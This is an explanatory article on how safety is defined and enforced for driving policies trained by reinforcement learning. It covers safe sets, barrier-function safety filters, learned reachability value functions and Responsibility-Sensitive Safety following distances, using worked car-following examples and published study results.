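# How safety is defined for driving policies trained by reinforcement learning

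## How a driving policy is learned, and what a definition of safety must do

A driving policy is the rule an automated vehicle uses to turn what its sensors perceive into steering, braking and acceleration. Increasingly, this rule is a neural network that is trained rather than written by hand. In reinforcement learning, the network learns by trial and error. It drives, a formula scores the drive, and an algorithm adjusts the network to make higher-scoring behaviour more likely. Engineers write the scoring formula rather than instructions for when to brake or how to merge, so for the car to be safe, they must define precisely what counts as safe, either in the formula or alongside it.

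Safety is hard to define formally, even when the rule is as simple as "never collide". Krasowski (2024), in *Guaranteeing Complex Safety Specifications for Autonomous Vehicles via Reinforcement Learning*, points out that a loose formal version can leave only trivial behaviour provably safe, such as standing still at a junction. Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, considered the industry standards, including ISO 26262 (on malfunctioning electronics) and SOTIF (on systems that work as designed but not well enough), and found no definition of safety that a developer could build into a training score.

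### Learning by trial and error

Reinforcement learning describes driving as a long series of small decisions. At each time step the world is in some state, which for driving means the positions, speeds and headings of the car and of everything near it. The policy receives an observation of that state, usually an incomplete one, and picks an action: a steering angle and an acceleration, say, or a coarser choice such as "change lane". The world moves on by one step, and the training program issues a reward, a single number that might be positive for progress along the route and negative for hitting something. Training searches for the policy π with the largest expected total:

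$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t\right]$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The value of γ matters for safety because it determines how much a future crash counts. If the car makes ten decisions a second and γ is 0.99, the penalty for a crash ten seconds ahead counts at 37 per cent of its full value, and for one thirty seconds ahead at 5 per cent. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average over everything uncertain in the formula, so maximizing it favours policies that do well on average.

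An untrained network acts almost at random and crashes constantly, so developers train it in a simulator, a program that computes how the car and the surrounding traffic move after each action. One simulated drive is an episode. It ends when the car arrives, crashes or runs out of time, and the simulator then resets to a new starting situation. The algorithm uses these episodes to identify which actions led to more reward than expected, and makes those actions more likely. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used algorithm, also limits how much one update can change the policy, because large changes tend to make training unstable. Waymo (2026), which operates driverless taxis, reports billions of virtual miles of practice, and its examples include a simulated encounter with a vehicle driving the wrong way.

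For this to work, the simulation has to run in a closed loop, meaning that the traffic and later states depend on what the policy does. A replayed recording is not enough because, as Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* explains, recorded traffic behaves the same way whether the car under test brakes, swerves or does nothing.

The main alternative is imitation, in which developers collect recordings of people driving and adjust the network until its output matches what the people did. This requires no simulated crashes and tends to produce natural-looking driving, but the network is never trained on the consequences of its own mistakes. A small steering error puts the car slightly outside the situations in the recordings, where the next error is likely to be larger. NVIDIA, which supplies driving models and simulation tools to developers, gives this compounding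 of errors as a reason to train in a closed loop. *DriveZero* (Wang, 2026) adds that the quality and coverage of the recordings limit what an imitating system learns.

*DriveZero* attempts to train a driving policy without using human trajectories as a target. It turns real driving logs into interactive simulated worlds, uses PPO to train a "teacher" policy in them, and then trains a camera-only planner on the teacher's drives. On nuPlan, a benchmark for driving planners, the teacher (with a search over candidate actions added at test time) averaged 93.57 and outscored a replay of the human driver's own trajectory on all three sets of test scenarios. The result is impressive, but it was obtained in simulation, and whether the higher score means safer driving depends on what the benchmark counts as good driving.

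Developers now commonly combine the two methods. NVIDIA describes reinforcement learning as a second stage for a policy first trained on logged expert trajectories, and it used such a stage to train its 34-billion-parameter driving model, Alpamayo 2 Super.

### Failure, safety and risk

A car one metre from a concrete wall and heading straight for it at 30 m/s (108 km/h) has not hit anything yet, but it can no longer avoid a crash. Good brakes slow a car by about 8 m/s every second, so it needs $v^2/2b = 900/16 \approx 56$ metres to stop, where $v$ is its speed and $b$ its deceleration. Full braking over the remaining metre would slow it only to about 29.7 m/s, and there is no time to steer away.

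This car is outside the failure set, which contains the states that count as failure in themselves. For the wall, these are the states where the distance $d$ is zero or less. The car is also outside the safe set, which contains the states from which it can still stay out of the failure set forever. If we ignore steering, the safe states for the wall are those with $d > v^2/2b$, so at 30 m/s the car must be more than 56 metres away. In the states outside both sets, the car has not yet crashed but can no longer avoid crashing. Derajić (2026), in *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation*, uses the established name for these states, inevitable collision states.

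Because of the band, a rule against touching things is not a usable definition of safety. A controller that obeys such a rule one step at a time will eventually reach a state in which no available action satisfies it. *Safe Value Functions* (2021) describes this problem in general form. In *The Safety Filter*, Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023) give the standard remedy, which is to call a set of states safe if it contains no failure state and if, from every state in it, some action keeps the next state in the set. The second condition reduces a question about the endless future to a check on a single step, because a car that can always stay in the set for one more step can stay there indefinitely.

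Many sets pass this test, and some are useless. For example, the set of all states in which the car is parked clear of obstacles passes, since the car can remain parked. Hsu and colleagues recall early self-driving prototypes that failed to find a safe gap on a moderately busy highway and took the off-ramp instead. Engineers want the largest set that passes, and the unqualified term "the safe set" refers to that one.

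Unlike a safe set, a risk function gives a state, an action or a whole trajectory a number for how likely or how severe a collision is. It need not separate safe states from those in which a collision is unavoidable. A simple example uses time-to-collision (TTC), the time until two road users, or a car and a wall, would touch if both kept their present motion; a shorter time means a higher risk. TTC can rank situations differently from the safe set. Suppose one car is 50 metres from the wall at 30 m/s and another is 15 metres from it at 10 m/s. The fast car has a TTC of 1.67 seconds and cannot stop in time. The slow car has a TTC of 1.5 seconds but needs only 6 metres to stop. An alarm set at 1.6 seconds would go off for the slow car but not for the fast one. However, TTC needs no model of the brakes, and risk functions more generally can express that one dangerous situation is twice as likely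 to end badly as another, or would end in a worse injury, which membership of a set cannot.

Krasowski's example of an unsafe state is a car following another so closely that a crash is unavoidable if the leading car suddenly brakes. Unlike an unavoidable crash into a wall, this crash is not certain, because the leading car may never brake. Whether the state belongs to the safe set therefore depends on what we assume about the leading car. We can assume the worst behaviour within stated bounds, or assign probabilities and accept a small chance of failure. Hsu and colleagues are wary of using probabilities for driving, because a statistical assessment tends to miss rare and extreme events even when they matter most. Derajić notes that worst-case assumptions, on the other hand, can leave a robot in a dense crowd with no permissible way forward. With either approach, a claim that a state is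 safe holds only under its assumptions. For a vehicle, these include its operational design domain, which is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which the system is designed to drive.

### Where a definition acts

During training, a definition of safety becomes part of the signal the policy learns from, either as a penalty inside the reward or as a separate cost. It has to produce a number, preferably at many steps, because crashes alone are too rare for the algorithm to learn much from. A definition that acts only during training is weak because training optimises an average. If the penalty for a crash is 100 points and a bold manoeuvre ends in a crash once in a thousand attempts, the danger subtracts only 0.1 points from the expected total, and a slightly faster trip can outweigh it. Krasowski therefore classes methods that work through the reward as soft, because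 they achieve safety in expectation but guarantee nothing in states that the policy did not meet in training.

A safety filter can also apply a definition of safety while the car is driving. The filter sits between the policy and the controls, lets an action through if it keeps the car in the safe set, and replaces it otherwise. This requires a yes-or-no answer for each action, not just a graded score. The filter must produce that answer before the car carries out the action, within a fraction of a second, using only the information available to the car at that moment. The same filter can supervise a neural network, a conventional planner or a human operator without any change to them. But according to Derajić, its guarantee is only as reliable as the model, the assumptions about uncertainty and the safe set it relies on.

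Evaluation happens after the drive, so it is less constrained than training or the checks made in the car. Evaluators can use hindsight, measure whole trajectories and compare the car with other drivers. They should not only reuse the training reward, because a policy that has learned to score well without driving well will score well again. Waymo uses closed-loop simulation for training, an independent layer in the car to check every proposed trajectory, and a separate AI critic to look for undesirable driving.

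A developer can use different definitions of safety in these places, and few definitions suit them all. For example, a collision count is natural to report after a million miles, but a filter can't use it because it has to act before a collision happens.

### The claim in an assurance case

Before a learned driving system goes on the road, someone has to argue that it is safe enough. An assurance case, which regulators usually call a safety case, is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Narrower claims together support the main claim, and they rest on evidence such as test results, analyses, and records of how the developers trained the system.

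A small example from Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025), in *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*, shows how much the wording of a safety claim matters. They trained a simulated delivery vehicle and set it three requirements: reach the goal before its energy runs out in at least 60 per cent of missions, spend no more than 20 time steps in hazardous zones, and hit the obstacle in at most 10 per cent of missions. In 500 trials with random starting positions, the vehicle met all three requirements. It reached the goal 60.8 per cent of the time, spent an average of 15.5 steps in the zones and collided in 5.4 per cent of trials. In 250 trials that began close to the obstacle, the success rate fell to 57.6 per cent and the average time in the zones rose to 23.5 steps, so the vehicle failed both of those requirements.

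Both tests used the same policy, but the claim had to cover a different set of situations in each. Even the better result doesn't establish that the policy meets the second requirement, which forbids any mission with more than 20 steps in the zones. The average was 15.5, but many missions could still exceed the limit. Saying only that "the vehicle is safe" would leave out these details, and no test can confirm or refute that statement until someone specifies which events count, how often they may occur and under what conditions.

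### Five positions and two states

There are five main positions on how to define safety. Under the first, a car is safe as long as it stays in the safe set, the situations from which it can still avoid a collision. Under the second, a car is safe if it keeps the duties of a responsible driver and so never causes a collision, even though somebody else may still run into it. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) expresses this view as a set of formulas for safe distances and required responses. The third defines safety as distance from a crash, which researchers measure with near misses (encounters without contact that come closer than a chosen threshold) or with risk functions learned from data. The fourth, common in work on reinforcement learning, treats safety as a cost, a signal for unsafe events whose expected total has to stay below a limit while the policy maximises its reward. Under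 the fifth, a car is safe if it does better than a careful human driver would.

Real systems combine definitions of safety. Engineers might train a policy under a cost limit, filter its actions with a safe set and then compare its crash record with that of human drivers. Imrie and colleagues describe one combination, SARL, which adds a safety layer based on RSS to a policy trained by reinforcement learning and keeps that layer active during both training and use.

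Two simple traffic situations show where the positions differ. In both, a car with a learned policy follows another car on a straight road at 20 m/s (72 km/h), with a gap of 25 metres between its front bumper and the other car's rear bumper. In state A, the front car also travels at 20 m/s, so the gap stays constant as long as neither car changes speed. In state B, the front car travels at 10 m/s, so the gap is closing. Neither state is in the failure set. The description doesn't specify how hard each car can brake, how quickly the learned car responds or what the front car will do next, so any definition that depends on these must assume them.

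## Safety as always having a way to avoid a collision

In state B, the car with the learned policy is 25 metres behind a car that is travelling 10 m/s more slowly. Whether this is safe depends on what both cars can still do. If the rear car has good brakes and responds at once, it can stop in time even if the front car brakes as hard as possible, but not if it responds a second later. Control theorists call a state safe if the car can still avoid a collision from then on, and the safe set is the set of all such states.

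The case for this definition is strong. The boundary of the safe set marks the last point at which braking or steering can still prevent a collision. Unlike an average reward, the definition also does not let shorter journey times offset crashes.

For reinforcement learning, the main advantage of this definition is that nobody has to understand the neural network. Krasowski contrasts two ways to verify a learned policy. Offline verification checks the finished policy in every state it might encounter. For a car, that means every possible traffic situation, and engineers would have to repeat the process after each update to the network. Online verification determines which actions are safe in the current state only. The guarantee comes from this check rather than from the network, so it covers an untrained policy that acts at random as well as a finished one.

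### The worst case as a number

To turn the definition into mathematics, let $l(x)$ be the signed distance to failure in state $x$. It is positive while the car is clear of everything, zero at contact and negative inside the failure set. For one car following another, $l$ is simply the gap. The reachability value function is

$$V(x) = \max_{u}\,\min_{d}\,\min_{t \ge 0}\; l(x_t)$$

Here $u$ is the car's own driving, which may respond to events, and the disturbance $d$ is everything the car does not control, such as the front car's braking. $V(x)$ is the closest the car comes to failure if it drives as well as possible and everyone else behaves as badly as the assumptions permit. The states with $V(x) \ge 0$ form the largest safe set. From any state outside it, some permitted behaviour by others leads to a collision no matter what the car does.

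For car following we can work out $V$ by hand. The worst thing the front car can do is brake as hard as possible, and the best response is to do the same. Suppose both cars can brake at $b = 8$ m/s² and the rear car responds without delay. From 20 m/s the rear car needs 25 metres to stop. In state B the front car stops in 6.25 metres, so the gap shrinks from 25 metres to 6.25. In state A both cars need 25 metres and the gap stays at 25. In general, the gap that remains once both cars have stopped is

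$$h = \text{gap} - \frac{v^2}{2b} + \frac{v_{\text{front}}^2}{2b}$$

This function is the braking-distance barrier. It equals 25 metres in state A and 6.25 metres in state B, so both states are safe under these assumptions. When the rear car is at least as fast as the front car, $h$ equals $V$. When the rear car is slower, the gap is already at its smallest, so $V$ equals the present gap. *Ensuring Safety of Learning-Based Motion Planners Using Control Barrier Functions* (Wang, 2022) uses the same $h$ for motorway driving and also assumes no delay and equal brakes.

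The simplifications matter a great deal. If the rear car carries on at constant speed for one second before it brakes, it covers another 20 metres. The required gap rises to 20 metres in state A and 38.75 metres in state B. State A is still safe, with 5 metres to spare, but state B is now unsafe. Krasowski, Wang and Althoff, in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Lane Changing Using Set-Based Prediction*, assumed a reaction time of 0.32 seconds and braking at 11.5 m/s². With their figures state B requires 19.4 metres and is safe again. Engineers can agree on the definition and on every measurement of the scene and still disagree about state B, because they assume different brakes and reaction times. (RSS distances come from similar arithmetic, with their own assumptions about who brakes and how hard.)

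### Why the car never leaves the set

Knowing that a state is safe is not enough to keep the car safe, because a policy can drive out of the safe set. Engineers want forward invariance, the property that a car which starts inside the set and follows a given rule never leaves it. A barrier function provides such a rule. In Shu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LA-RL*, a motorway planner with a language model as its policy, the rule takes this form:

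$$h(\text{next}) \ge (1-\gamma)\,h(\text{now}), \qquad 0 < \gamma \le 1$$

Here $\gamma$ is the largest fraction of the remaining margin that the car may use up in one step. It is not the discount factor from reinforcement learning, although both usually have the same symbol. After $k$ steps, $h$ is at least $(1-\gamma)^k$ times its starting value. This lower bound can approach zero but never becomes negative, so a car that obeys the rule stays in the set.

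The proof is incomplete until we know that the car can always obey. For the braking-distance barrier, let $a$ and $a_{\text{front}}$ be the decelerations of the two cars. Differentiating $h$ gives

$$\frac{dh}{dt} = v_{\text{front}} - v + \frac{v\,a}{b} - \frac{v_{\text{front}}\,a_{\text{front}}}{b}$$

If the rear car brakes fully, then $a = b$, its speed cancels out, and $v_{\text{front}}(1 - a_{\text{front}}/b)$ remains. The proof requires that the front car cannot brake harder than $b$, which keeps this expression from being negative. Full braking therefore never reduces $h$, so the rear car always has at least one action that satisfies the rule.

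Many plausible barriers fail because the car can reach a state where no action keeps them from becoming negative. For example, the barrier $h = \text{gap} - 5$ requires the car to stay at least 5 metres behind the vehicle ahead. If the gap is exactly 5 metres and closing at 10 m/s, $h$ becomes negative in the next instant however hard the car brakes. Wang criticises several earlier driving systems on similar grounds. Their barriers used only relative position and speed, which prevented collisions over the planned few seconds but could leave the car in a state where an accident soon followed.

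### One step of a safety filter

A safety filter applies the rule to each action the policy proposes. Suppose the car is in state B, the filter runs every 0.1 seconds, γ is 0.2, and the policy proposes to hold the car's speed. What the front car will do in the next tenth of a second is unknown, so the calculation assumes the front car brakes fully, at 8 m/s².

The front car then slows from 10 to 9.2 m/s and moves 0.96 metres, while the rear car moves 2 metres. The gap falls to 23.96 metres, and

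$$h(\text{next}) = 23.96 - \frac{20^2}{16} + \frac{9.2^2}{16} \approx 4.25$$

The rule requires at least $0.8 \times 6.25 = 5.0$, so the filter rejects the proposal. Each m/s² of braking adds about 0.25 metres to the next value of $h$, so the car must brake at about 3 m/s² to meet the rule. Holding speed would not have caused a crash in that step or taken the car out of the safe set, but it would have used about a third of the remaining margin in a tenth of a second, and the rule allows only a fifth. In state A the same proposal takes $h$ from 25 to about 23, well above the required 20, so the filter accepts it.

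The value of γ determines how early the filter acts. With γ = 1, the rule only requires that the next $h$ is not negative. The policy could then hold 20 m/s until about 2 metres of margin were left, and then the filter would brake almost fully. A smaller γ produces earlier and gentler corrections but also rules out more actions.

Real traffic imposes several such rules at once. Wang's filter has barriers for the car in front, the car behind, lane edges and the speed limit, as well as limits on tyre grip. Among the actions that satisfy all of them, it selects the one closest to the policy's proposal:

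$$u = \arg\min_{u'}\; \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert u' - u_{\text{policy}} \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to every barrier condition}$$

The conditions are linear in the steering and acceleration commands, so this is a quadratic program, which a computer can solve quickly. But the conditions can conflict. Braking for the car in front may bring the car behind too close, and another driver who cuts in illegally may put the car outside the safe set. Wang's filter then replaces the full safe distance to the car behind with a weaker rule against touching it, and allows the car more than one time step to return to the safe set. Shu and colleagues add a slack mechanism for a similar reason. The car still stays in the set if engineers loosen only the limit on how fast $h$ may fall, but if they loosen the requirement that $h$ stay positive, they lose the guarantee for that step.

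### Checking a whole manoeuvre

A lane change involves up to six neighbouring vehicles and takes about two seconds, so it is hard to cover with one formula. Krasowski, Wang and Althoff instead used set-based prediction. Most planners predict where another vehicle will probably go, whereas a set-based prediction covers everywhere it could be at each moment, given the limits of its engine, brakes and tyres and rules such as not reversing on a motorway. If the learned car's planned path avoids all these regions, no permitted behaviour by the other vehicles can cause a collision during the predicted period.

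The regions fill the road after a few seconds, so the filter can verify a plan for only a short period, 2.7 seconds in this study, and the car needs something safe to do when that period ends. The filter therefore adds full braking to the end of each planned path and checks that the car would end in a state from which it can stay safe indefinitely. If no action passes, a fail-safe controller takes over. In this study it was an adaptive cruise control, separately proven safe, that keeps the car in its lane at a safe distance. The car therefore always has either a newly verified action or the fail-safe controller available.

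The researchers tested this on highD, a set of drone recordings of German motorways. They removed one vehicle from each recording and trained a policy with PPO to drive from that vehicle's first position to its last one. The policy chose between changing lanes to the left, changing lanes to the right and going straight, after the filter had removed any unsafe options. On the test recordings, the filtered agents caused no collisions, while the unfiltered agents caused collisions in 0.8 to 1.3 per cent of scenarios. However, the unfiltered agents reached the goal more often, in 95.0 to 97.1 per cent of scenarios, compared with 87.5 per cent for filtered agents with one type of network and 75.4 per cent for those with another.

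The figure of zero collisions covers only collisions that the learned car caused. The recorded vehicles could not react to the car and sometimes drove into the back of it, and the researchers excluded those scenarios. In dense traffic, the predicted regions left little free road, so the car drove more cautiously than people do. The human drivers in the recordings sometimes drove closer than the safe distance that the filter enforced.

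Krasowski, Zhang and Althoff, in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Urban Driving using Invariably Safe Braking Sets*, extended the method to junctions, where stopping in the middle may be more dangerous than driving on. Their filter has two fail-safe manoeuvres, braking to a standstill or accelerating out of the junction and then braking. It also keeps the car out of any part of the junction that another vehicle could occupy at the same time. In tests on recorded urban traffic, the filtered agent again caused no collisions.

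### Filtering in training, in use or both

The filter can be active while the policy learns, while it drives, or both, and the two motorway studies tested most of these combinations. The table gives their results on recorded traffic. For the lane-changing study, it shows the better of the two filtered agents, whose network has a short-term memory, and its unfiltered counterpart. The last two rows are for an agent that lost reward during training whenever the filter corrected it.

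| Use of the filter | Krasowski and colleagues: collisions | Goal reached | Wang: collisions | Goal reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 1.3% | 95.0% | 3.07% | 83.36% |
| In training and in use | 0% | 87.5% | 0% | 93.22% |
| In use only | 0% | 87% | not tested | not tested |
| In training, then removed | 23% | 25% lower than with no filter | 29.27% | 47.74% |
| In training with a penalty, and in use | not tested | not tested | 0% | 88.11% |
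| In training with a penalty, then removed | not tested | not tested | 4.33% | 89.95% |

The clearest result in both studies is that agents trained with the filter collide far more often once it is removed than agents trained without one. Krasowski and colleagues attribute this to the filtered agents never having met the dangerous situations that carried large penalties. The filter had always braked for them, so the reward did not train the network to brake. Avoiding collisions with the filter in place is therefore no evidence that the policy itself drives safely.

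In the lane-changing study, adding the filter only after training worked about as well as using it throughout. Agents trained without the filter caused no collisions once they had it, and they reached the goal about as often as the best agent trained with it. If training takes place in a simulator, where crashes are harmless, leaving the filter out until afterwards saves a lot of computing time. A training step took 5.46 seconds with the filter and 0.112 seconds without it. The filtered agents needed only a third as many steps, but their training still took about 16 times as long.

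Penalising the policy for the filter's corrections makes it less dependent on the filter. In Wang's study, the penalty cut the collision rate after the filter was removed from 29.27 to 4.33 per cent, close to the 3.07 per cent of the agent that never had a filter. The penalty also helped with the filter still in place in SUMO, a traffic simulator in which the other vehicles react. The filtered agent reached the goal in 68.78 per cent of scenarios without the penalty and 82.42 per cent with it. The unfiltered agent reached it in 88.01 per cent, so the advantage that filtering had shown on recorded traffic did not carry over to SUMO.

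Xu and Alrifaee (2026), in *Beyond Safety Filtering*, dropped the filter and kept only the penalty. They trained vehicles to cross a simulated junction together and penalised each action according to how far it violated the barrier conditions. To measure how much the policy would still rely on a filter, they calculated the correction a filter would have made at each step but carried out the uncorrected action. Their best policy scored 1.3 per cent on this measure, compared with 10.0 per cent for a policy trained with penalties for short distances and 1.9 per cent for one trained with penalties based on time-to-collision.

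The best policies trained with the barrier and time-to-collision penalties also earned similar total rewards, at 8.5 and 7.7. The barrier penalty mainly helped by needing less tuning. Averaged over all the settings the researchers tried, it earned 7.2, while the time-to-collision penalty earned −2.3. The vehicles were model-sized, had a top speed of 1 m/s, and shared their positions with one another, so these results are weak evidence about ordinary traffic. Without a filter, the car can also still take any unsafe action the trained policy chooses.

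### When a filter costs nothing

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, a safety filter does not reduce long-run performance. Engineers commonly assume that it must, because a filter takes options away from the policy. The paper compares two learning problems. In one, the learner searches for the highest-scoring policy among those that have no chance of entering the failure set. In the other, the learner ignores safety, but every action passes through a filter before it takes effect.

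Their theorem has three parts:

- In the filtered problem the system never leaves the safe set, however bad the policies are along the way.
- Any learning algorithm that converges on ordinary problems of this type also converges on the filtered one.
- If a policy scores within ε of the best possible in the filtered problem, then the same policy, run through the same filter, is within ε of the best safe policy.

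The result depends on what Oh and colleagues call a perfect filter, which changes an action only if it could take the system out of the largest safe set. The filter leaves policies that are already safe unchanged, so it removes no safe policy from the search. Every filtered policy is safe, so none can score higher than the best safe policy. The best achievable score is therefore the same in both problems.

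The theorem assumes that a perfect filter exists and does not change over time. It also assumes that every training episode starts inside the safe set, that the rewards are bounded, and that neither the rewards nor the rules of the environment change. The sets and functions must also meet some technical conditions. The assumption about the filter is by far the hardest to meet in driving. To build a perfect filter, engineers would have to know the exact largest safe set and every state that could follow each action.

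A filter with a smaller safe set still prevents failures, but the learner can find only the best policy that the filter allows. The set-based filter has a smaller safe set because its short list of fail-safe manoeuvres leaves out some ways of escaping. This is one reason why the fall in goal-reaching from 95.0 to 87.5 per cent in the lane-changing study doesn't contradict the theorem. Another is that the theorem compares the filtered policy with the best safe policy, and the agent that scored 95.0 per cent was not safe.

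The theorem also does not cover how long learning takes. Wang's results in the interactive simulator suggest that this matters in practice. The two filtered agents had the same filter, but one reached the goal in 82.42 per cent of scenarios and the other in only 68.78 per cent. The filter would have let the second agent drive as the first did, but it had not learned to do so by the time training ended.

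### Learning the safe set

To build a nearly perfect filter, engineers need the value function $V$ for systems where no one can derive it by hand. The conventional method computes $V$ at every point of a grid, but the number of points multiplies with each additional variable. Oh and colleagues put the limit at about six continuous variables, and the problem of one car avoiding one obstacle already has that many. For larger problems, researchers train a neural network to approximate $V$.

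They start from an equation that $V$ has to satisfy. Let $f(x,u)$ be the state that follows action $u$ in state $x$, and leave out the disturbance for simplicity. Then

$$V(x) = \min\{\,l(x),\; \max_{u} V(f(x,u))\,\}$$

The closest the car will ever come to failure is either its present margin or the best it can achieve from the next state on, whichever is smaller. In principle, a network could learn $V$ by adjusting its output until the two sides agree. But too many functions satisfy the equation. If $V$ has the same very low value everywhere, lower than any possible $l$, the two sides agree in every state, and training could settle on the conclusion that every car is about to crash. The discounted safety Bellman equation removes these false solutions:

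$$V(x) = (1-\gamma)\,l(x) + \gamma\,\min\{\,l(x),\; \max_{u} V(f(x,u))\,\}$$

Here γ is again a discount factor between 0 and 1. The added term ties the value to the real margin in each state. For a version with disturbances, *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance* (Jiang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) proves that each update multiplies the largest error by at most γ. Repeated updates therefore converge to a single solution. The equation has the same form as those for learning ordinary rewards, except that it takes a minimum where they take a sum, so safe moments cannot make up for a collision.

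Discounting makes the value function overestimate safety. Suppose the margin is 10 metres now, but every available action leads to a state with value −1. The true value is −1, so the state is unsafe. With γ = 0.9, the equation gives $0.1 \times 10 + 0.9 \times (-1) = 0.1$, which wrongly places the state in the safe set. With γ = 0.99, it gives −0.89. The error disappears as γ approaches 1, so developers set γ close to 1.

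The network's approximation errors remain. Oh and colleagues trained a value function like this for a simulated robot car in Safety Gymnasium, a benchmark where the robot has to avoid walls and pillars. A filter that relied only on the network's values still allowed some collisions, although fewer than occurred in training without a filter. A second version of the filter simulated each action, followed by a learned emergency manoeuvre, and allowed the action only if the robot came to a safe stop. This version had no violations in any of five training runs on either task, and the resulting policies scored as well as the unfiltered ones or better. As with the fail-safe plans for lane changing, the network only proposes a manoeuvre, and a separate calculation checks it. The method requires an accurate simulation and a final state known to be safe, such as standing still in an empty arena. A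 car that stops on a motorway may not be safe.

### The learned safe set as a training cost

Jiang and colleagues applied the learned value function to a real car on a slippery surface with a friction coefficient of about 0.3. A car on such a surface can brake at only about 3 m/s², so it needs about 38 metres to stop from 15 m/s. State B would require a gap of 50 metres, even with no delay. Steering around an obstacle may be the only way to avoid it, but steering too sharply makes the car spin. Their failure set therefore includes loss of stability as well as collisions.

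The data came from five professional drivers, who carried out more than 300 avoidance tests around a stationary obstacle. Adding mirrored and shifted copies brought the total to about 4.4 million transitions from one state to the next, and the value function was trained on these with γ = 0.99. The unsafe region it learned extended well beyond the obstacle and grew longer as the car's speed rose from 10 to 15 m/s, as expected from the physics.

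Jiang and colleagues call the resulting safe set a motion safety set. They used it to define a cost during training rather than as a filter. The cost was zero inside the set and rose towards one as the car moved further outside. They trained the policy in simulation with a Lagrangian method, which raises the weight on the cost when the cost exceeds its limit. For comparison, they trained another policy the same way, but based its cost only on the present margin $l$.

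Neither policy collided with the obstacle in the simulated tests, which used ten random seeds. With the learned safe set, the car got round the obstacle and back to its lane in every run, while the policy without foresight did so in only 70 per cent. Its other runs ended in failures such as leaving the road or turning too far sideways. Jiang and colleagues use negative values for safe states. With the sign reversed to match $V$ and $h$ above, the smallest margin was 0.019 with the learned safe set and 0.001 without it. The comparison of margins is weaker evidence, because the learned value function used to measure both policies' margins had also helped to train one of them.

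The researchers then tested the policy on a real car at about 15 m/s with its electronic stability control switched off. Compared with a conventional planner and controller, the policy reduced the peak sideways speed from 1.24 to 0.67 m/s and the peak rate of rotation from 32.1 to 15.5 degrees per second, and it used less than half the peak steering angle. The researchers report only one comparison on the real car, with a stationary obstacle.

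The learned set also provides a weaker guarantee than its definition suggests. $V$ is defined to allow for the worst disturbance at every step, but the network was trained on the next states that the test car recorded, so it learned only from the disturbances that occurred on the test track. The policy also drove without a filter, so nothing would have corrected it if it had started to leave the set.

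## Safety as keeping the duties of a responsible driver

A car in the middle lane of a busy motorway has other vehicles in front, behind and on both sides. If they all closed in at once, the car could not avoid a collision. So if we allow for everything those vehicles could physically do, the car is outside the safe set, even though it is driving normally. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, use this example to argue that no one can guarantee a car will never be in a collision, because it could avoid such situations only by staying parked. They propose guaranteeing instead that the car will never cause a collision and will drive carefully enough to compensate for reasonable mistakes by other drivers.

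Researchers at Mobileye, a company that develops driver-assistance and self-driving systems, created a model called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). It builds on the duty of care in tort law, the branch of law that deals with compensation for harm. This duty requires people to take reasonable care when their actions could hurt others. Nobody could drive while preparing for the worst that everyone else might do, so drivers make reasonable assumptions about each other. RSS turns one set of these assumptions into formulas.

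The RSS formulas had to agree with how people interpret the law, and engineers had to be able to prove that a car obeys them. The formulas also had to leave the car agile enough for normal traffic, because an overcautious car confuses other drivers and blocks the road. Like a safety filter, RSS does not depend on how the car makes its decisions.

The formulas are based on five common-sense rules. Drivers must not hit the car in front, cut in recklessly, or insist on their right of way when somebody is already in the way. They must take care where they cannot see, and they must avoid a crash if they can do so without causing another.

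### The safe following distance

For the first rule, RSS specifies a minimum gap to the car in front:

$$d_{\min} = \max\left\{0,\;\; v_r\,\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + a\rho)^2}{2b_{\min}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_{\max}}\right\}$$

Here $v_r$ and $v_f$ are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the response time, the delay before the rear car starts to brake. In the worst case, the rear car accelerates at its maximum rate $a$ during this delay. The first two terms are the distance it covers in that time, and the third is the distance it then needs to stop, braking at $b_{\min}$ from its higher speed. The last term subtracts the distance the front car travels if it brakes at $b_{\max}$, the hardest braking the rear driver has to expect.

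The rear car can usually brake harder than $b_{\min}$. Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, describes $b_{\min}$ as the hardest comfortable braking and $b_{\max}$ as emergency braking. The formula therefore requires a gap large enough that the rear car can stop comfortably when the front car makes an emergency stop.

Suppose ρ is 1 second, $a$ is 2 m/s², $b_{\min}$ is 4 m/s² and $b_{\max}$ is 8 m/s². From 20 m/s, the rear car covers 21 metres before it brakes and 60.5 metres while braking. In state A the front car needs 25 metres to stop, so the required gap is 56.5 metres. In state B the front car needs 6.25 metres, so the required gap is 75.25 metres. The actual gap is 25 metres, so both states count as dangerous.

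In state A, the braking-distance barrier required only 20 metres, assuming full braking after a one-second delay at constant speed. "Dangerous" in RSS therefore means that somebody now has a duty to respond, even if a collision can still be avoided.

The table shows how the required gap changes with the assumptions. The maximum acceleration stays at 2 m/s² throughout.

| Response time | Rear car brakes at | Front car brakes at | Required gap, state A | Required gap, state B |
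|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 4 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 56.5 m | 75.25 m |
| 0.3 s | 4 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 34.1 m | 52.9 m |
| 1 s | 8 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 26.25 m | 45 m |
| 0.3 s | 8 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 7.6 m | 26.4 m |
| 1 s | 4 m/s² | stops instantly | 81.5 m | 81.5 m |

The second row uses example values that Hasuo quotes, and both states remain dangerous. The rear car's assumed braking makes the largest difference. Doubling it shrinks the required gap by 30 metres. If we also shorten the response time, state A becomes safe and the gap in state B is only 1.4 metres too short.

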